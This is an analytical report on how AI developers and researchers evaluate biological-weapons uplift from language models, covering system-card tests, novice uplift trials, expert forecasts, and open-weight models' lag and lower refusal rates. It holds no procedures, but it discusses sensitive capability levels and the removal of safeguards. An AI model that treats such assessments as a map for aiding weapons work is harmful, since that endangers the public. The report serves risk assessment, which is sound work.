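Predicting results is only part of what an expert would need. OpenAI names coming up with new ideas as another obstacle to reaching Critical. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards would produce sensitive information about existing and new threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The model struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

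The verdict concerns the Critical threshold and provides almost no evidence about the High threshold, which covers known threats. It is consistent with a July 2025 evaluation in which experts from the firm Signature Science found that ChatGPT agent could summarize published work but gave no significant help in designing new, feasible and dangerous threats. But the two experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialized knowledge at an early stage of a search. The Critical threshold concerns help to an expert, who would ask better questions, supply missing ideas and throw out bad ones. The result is therefore more reassuring about whether a model could produce new threats largely unaided than about how much it could help a skilled team.

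OpenAI also tried several exploratory tests on GPT-6.2 Astra. One asks the model to estimate whether experiments will support hypotheses, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another grades new computational biology methods for accuracy and originality. A third, designed by Sequitur Research, requires the model to run weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without further instructions, including recovering from mistakes. This last test is relevant to the other route to Critical, completing the engineering cycle without people, but OpenAI has not yet decided what score on it would be worrying.

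In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold. Testers can let a model attack real software in a closed environment and see whether it succeeds, but they cannot run an equivalent test with a biological weapon. This is largely why the biology decisions are still precautions.

### Whether the evidence justifies the decisions

In a June 2025 study, Epoch AI compared the published biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, while Epoch AI found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies described most of the other evaluations in too little detail for outsiders to tell what they measured.

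One of Anthropic's risk thresholds may have been impossible to reach. In a trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic treated a fivefold uplift as a sign of significant additional risk. People using only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125%, which nobody could have achieved if the maximum was 100%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish its range.

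Any threshold expressed as a multiple depends on the comparison group's score. A fivefold uplift is possible only if that score is 20% or less, so a better-prepared group can make the threshold impossible to reach even if the model hasn't changed. A threshold in percentage points, or a fixed final score, would be easier to interpret.

The criticism that methods are opaque now applies less to OpenAI, because its GPT-6 Astra card gives the number of questions, the threshold and the scores for each High test. It still applies where thresholds come from internal discussion that outsiders cannot examine.

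Epoch AI also found that the evaluations hardly covered physical skill or access to laboratories. A multiple-choice question cannot test tacit knowledge that people learn through hands-on work, and a written plan does not provide equipment. Both objections still hold. OpenAI's High tests consist of written questions, and in the Sequitur simulation the model started with a well-equipped, advanced facility, so the simulation could not measure how hard it is to get one.

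It is less clear how much this matters. Epoch AI notes that virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skills as far more important than the other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. It judged Anthropic's precaution largely justified because the evaluations, though not strong evidence that amateurs could make a weapon with AI, made it plausible enough that Anthropic could not rule it out. That judgment seems right, since the threshold decision required only a serious possibility.

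Other critics disagree about what the evidence shows. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) found that studies of the risk were early, often speculative and limited in their methods, and that they did not suggest an immediate danger from the models of the time. The paper's call for a clear account of how AI would cause harm, and a sound way of testing it, remains reasonable. Its conclusion about immediate danger is less convincing for today's models, because it rested on studies of much weaker ones and a lack of good studies is not evidence of safety.

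In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that models available in 2024 had already raised the risk. They say safety tests put too much weight on tacit knowledge, because people without formal training have sometimes completed difficult technical projects and much of the knowledge they need can be put into words. They also found that several models could describe the necessary steps accurately. This evidence weakens the claim that written help must be useless to a beginner. But the successful cases don't show how many people tried and failed, and an accurate description doesn't show that a novice could complete the work.

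Turner's review mainly concerns the gap between what such evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. The added risk is roughly the number of serious attempts, times the increase in the chance of success, times the harm from each success. Benchmarks give indirect evidence about the increase in the chance of success but none about the number of attempts. If a model raised the chance of success from 1% to 2%, it would add one success for every hundred attempts, but developers can't tell from a test score whether to expect one attempt or a hundred.

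### Secrecy and outside checks

Developers acknowledge some of these limits. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift. It relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimate and was funding longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

Companies also have a good reason to withhold some details. OpenAI kept the specific findings of its two pandemic experts inside the testing group because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. A malicious reader could even learn which approaches to avoid from a list of a model's wrong answers. Epoch AI accepts this argument in part, but points out that companies also leave out harmless information, such as the range of possible scores or who did the testing.

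Secrecy is a bigger problem because a company that finds a serious danger has to accept extra cost and delay. Epoch AI therefore suggests that people might trust tests more if they are done by independent organizations, which can see hazardous material without publishing it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, reported preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. This schedule left enough time to run benchmarks and for OpenAI to fix a weakness SecureBio had found in the model's refusals, but far too little for a new trial with people in a laboratory.

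## Forecasting when better scores will matter in practice

People planning safeguards, laws and laboratory trials have to guess what models will be able to do by the time those are ready. A forecaster has to define the event to be predicted, extend the trend in test scores, estimate how much the scores translate into help for real people, and allow for the same ability spreading to models anyone can download. So far, forecasters have expected scores to rise much more slowly than they did, and models to help beginners in a laboratory much more than they did.

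### Defining the event

An epidemic is the event that matters most. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when experts were asked to assume that, by early 2026, a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

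Nobody can check such a forecast within a useful time. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 97% if the risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely favor the lower estimate. The institute's later survey also counts accidental releases, so such an epidemic could happen without any help from AI.

A forecast of a test score is much easier to check than a forecast of actual harm, but a high score does not itself harm anyone. The most useful forecast is probably of an event such as "a quarter of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with a model's help", because a trial can show within months whether it is true, and it is closer to actual harm than a test score is.

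### Extending the trend

Most of the experts and superforecasters thought no model would match the top virology team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then tested this with SecureBio and found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, more than five years earlier than they had forecast. SecureBio had not yet published the Virology Capabilities Test when the institute ran the survey, so the forecasters had no public scores to extrapolate from.

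GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in November 2026. If scores keep rising at the recent pace of 1.3 points a month, a model will reach 80% in early 2028. At the slower pace of 2025, that would take until early 2029. But the pace has changed before, and scores may level off. Even a correct forecast would not show what a person could do with such a model.

o3 has met the condition, but this doesn't imply that the annual risk is now 1.5%. Someone who expects a capability after 2030, when asked to imagine it in early 2026, may picture a world in which AI has advanced much faster in every way, and estimate the risk in that world. When the institute surveyed a new panel after o3's result, the median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the definition of the event was slightly broader. The panels had different members, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that forecasters did not treat the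 VCT result alone as a reason to multiply the risk by five.

### Converting scores into help on a computer

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a formula for calculating risk directly from a model's capabilities as desirable but not feasible, because the links between them are too complex. It instead uses structured expert judgment, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss them as a group, and answer superforecasters' questions about their reasoning. A weakness of this approach is that experts have been badly wrong about this subject before. Trials with people provide a firmer basis for estimates.

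The largest effects come from work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Ten people without scientific training answered written questions, alternating between having AI models and only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

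AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices using AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A fourfold gain makes a person reliable if it raises their accuracy from 20% to 80%, but not if it raises it from 5% to 20%.

The models often did better alone than novices did when using them, and many participants would have scored higher by copying a model's answer. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a beginner will gain from a model. That gain could also grow without any new model, as people learn to use the existing ones better.

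Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a trial with more skilled participants. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
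| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The group with the newer Opus model did worse than the group with the older one, Opus 4.5, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

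Reducing the average number of failures may make almost no practical difference for a long time and then a large one. Suppose each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others. With an average of 6.6 failures, about 0.03% of protocols would have none. With 4.3, the share would be 0.7%, and with 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would call the result notable, it would be 15%. Real failures are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why a forecaster can't assume that the chance of success rises in proportion to average quality.

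Two months later, Anthropic reported on an exercise with Claude Mythos 5 in which two-person teams of general biologists outperformed teams with specialists in plant disease, the subject of the task. Expert graders estimated that the teams produced 40 to 95 working days' worth of output in two days. Anthropic partly discounted these results because models' real-world usefulness tends to lag behind their performance on well-defined tests, and because nobody tested the designs in a laboratory.

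### Converting scores into help in a laboratory

Wet-lab trials are rarer and their results are much weaker. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory had been preparing such a trial in 2024, and Los Alamos published a pilot in December 2025. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet.

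Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in o1's favor about a quarter of the time. The paper gives the totals after a second attempt as four of five with o1 and three of five without it, but it describes only two successes in the internet-only group, one on each attempt. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what o1 contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study mainly as a way of learning how to run such trials, and it is most useful for that purpose.

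*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

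Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the tasks even when they did not finish, and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

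Too few people finished for the main comparison to be very informative, so Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling of the chance of success (a ratio of 2). For a task that 30% of novices can do with the internet alone, it corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 79% with AI. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little, so some benefit is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

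The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial was so small that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result therefore does not show that AI is no help to novices in the laboratory.

The laboratory trial is evidence against very large effects. The top of its interval is just below the bottom of the interval for computer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of trial, and the two ratios measure different things. Still, the laboratory trial clearly did not show the fourfold gain seen on computer tasks.

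Part of the explanation is how people used the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Many experts expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but it was easier than planned for, even without AI. If designing DNA was the larger obstacle, newer models might remove more of it, since they have improved at DNA design.

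The setting was also unlike a real attempt. The researchers supplied a laboratory and all the materials and simplified some tasks, which made success easier. But they banned study outside the sessions and stopped after eight weeks, which made it harder.

### How forecasters did on the laboratory trial

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median predictions with the outcome:

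| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mostly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI, and the biosecurity experts ranked between them and the superforecasters. Judging by the medians, the virologists expected AI to add about 10 percentage points, not much more than the 8 that superforecasters expected. The groups were small, so the ranking may not be the same in another trial.

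After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of an outbreak, which is plausible because laboratory success is only one stage of an attack.

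The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters had all seen the same result, so their close agreement doesn't show that anyone can predict the next one that precisely. The 2030 forecast calls for particular caution because earlier forecasts of the VCT fell far short.

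### The time lag

The trial began on June 26, 2025, and the results came out on February 18, 2026. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it, so most of the evidence concerns models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. By December 2026, those models are well over a year old, and the best VCT score has risen by 17 points. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much GPT-6.2 Astra would help a novice. The success rate without AI will probably stay useful longest, because later trials can use it as a baseline.

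One of the trial's senior authors described its lessons in a piece published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The author argues that the main shortage is skilled people to run trials, and proposes running one about every six months to check what the benchmarks seem to show. Even on that schedule, if each trial took as long to report as this one, the newest published results would always be for models between eight and 14 months old.

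Few developers were running even small trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, whose trial on acquiring a biological weapon had groups of eight to ten people.

METR's proposal depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one that people have already downloaded.

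### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and try to train away its safeguards. A forecast therefore needs two dates, one for when a closed model can give dangerous help and a later one for when an open-weight model can.

Open-weight models seem to be only a short time behind closed models, though the gap depends on the test. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested 13 open-weight models, including its own, for the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% on the text questions of VCT-v2. Closed models scored about 54% on the original VCT in June and 58% in September, so the best open-weight model was roughly two to five months behind. On World-Class Biology, the best open-weight score was 47.9%. An early version of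 GPT-5.5 had scored 53.2% in April, which implies a lag of more than seven months.

These estimates are rough because Reflection left out the image questions on the VCT and counted refusals there as errors, and it may have graded the World-Class Biology answers differently from SecureBio. The scores can only narrow the lag to roughly between a few months and most of a year. If the lag is only a few months, an open-weight model could match a closed one before a trial of the closed model has reported its results.

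Open-weight models also tend to refuse less often, even before anyone alters them. Of 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should decline, Beam refused 64.6% and two other models refused 77.1% and 61.3%. None of the remaining ten refused more than 35.9%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, and leading models were closed and protected against attempts to get round their safeguards. Screening would still help if an open-weight model had the same ability, but the lower estimate would be less reassuring because the condition about closed models would no longer hold.

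### What the comparison is with

Reflection also ran a small trial that shows how the meaning of uplift is changing. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. There was no group with only internet access. The trial tested whether Beam would add to the danger from models that people could already download.

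The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user's 56 points made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is too weak to support that conclusion. It can't detect modest help because nearly everyone scored zero in the five hours, and it can't measure whether the models help more than the internet does because it had no internet-only group.

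Comparing a new model with existing ones is a reasonable way to decide whether its release increases risk, but this can miss small increases that add up over many releases. If each new model made a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, the novice's chance of success would almost double after seven releases. Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. That baseline stays fixed, but it is increasingly hard to recreate. For their internet-only group, Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that now appear in ordinary search results.
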